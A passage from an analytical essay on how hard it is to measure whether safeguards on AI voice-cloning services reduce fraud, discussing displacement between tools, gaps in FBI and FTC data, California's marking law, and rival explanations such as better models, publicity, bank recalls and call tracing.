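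Subtracting the change on the uncovered tools from the change on the covered ones is a common shortcut, but it overstates the fall in misuse when users move between them. Here it gives a fall of 150, which is too large because every clip that moves counts both as a loss for the covered services and as growth elsewhere. The more misuse a rule displaces, the more effective it appears. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that displaced users cannot join, such as frauds without a cloned voice.

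None of these statistics and studies makes this comparison. The FBI has only one year of AI-related complaints and does not publish the tools involved. Feffer and colleagues have only one day of data, and 404 Media counted files. California's marking law could provide a better opportunity because researchers could compare the services it covers with the smaller ones it leaves out. But the marks would distort the result by making clips from the larger services easier to identify, so recorded misuse of those services could rise even if actual misuse fell.

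### Other explanations for a rise or fall

Better models could increase fraud by making calls more convincing. Imposters posed as grandchildren long before voice cloning, but Rahul Sood of Pindrop said that the pace of such scams and the believability of the voices had "fundamentally changed" (Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025)). Pindrop sells fraud detection, so it benefits when people take the threat seriously. Better clones could also lower the FBI's new figure for complaints that mention AI, even as voice-cloning fraud grew, because fewer victims would notice anything artificial.

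Cheaper access should mainly increase the number of attempts, whereas better models should make each attempt more likely to succeed. The available figures combine these effects. In 2024 the number of fraud reports to the FTC stayed stable, but the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Scams may have become more effective, or people who had lost nothing may have stopped reporting them. Because the figures cover every kind of fraud, neither explanation would reveal much about voice cloning.

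Publicity also affects reporting. After a widely covered case such as the Biden call, more people know that voice cloning exists and may mention it in a complaint. A company that tightened its safeguards in response to the same case could then see reported misuse rise while actual misuse fell.

Banks and telephone companies can also reduce losses without any change in the cloning tools. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account after an email scam. The receiving bank had already frozen the account because of an FBI request, which allowed the city's bank to recall the money. The same defence would work against a payment made after a call in a cloned voice, but a count of losses would not include the attempt.

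The FTC, working with other authorities and an industry group, traces illegal calls to the companies that let them into the American telephone network. It has sent more than 30 warning letters and, by its own assessment, this has significantly disrupted scams from abroad. If so, calls from human imposters and calls in cloned voices should both have fallen. A consent check at a cloning service should reduce only cloned-voice calls, so counting the two kinds separately would help show which measure had worked. Police could start by asking every victim of an impersonation call whether they recognised the voice and whether they still have a recording.
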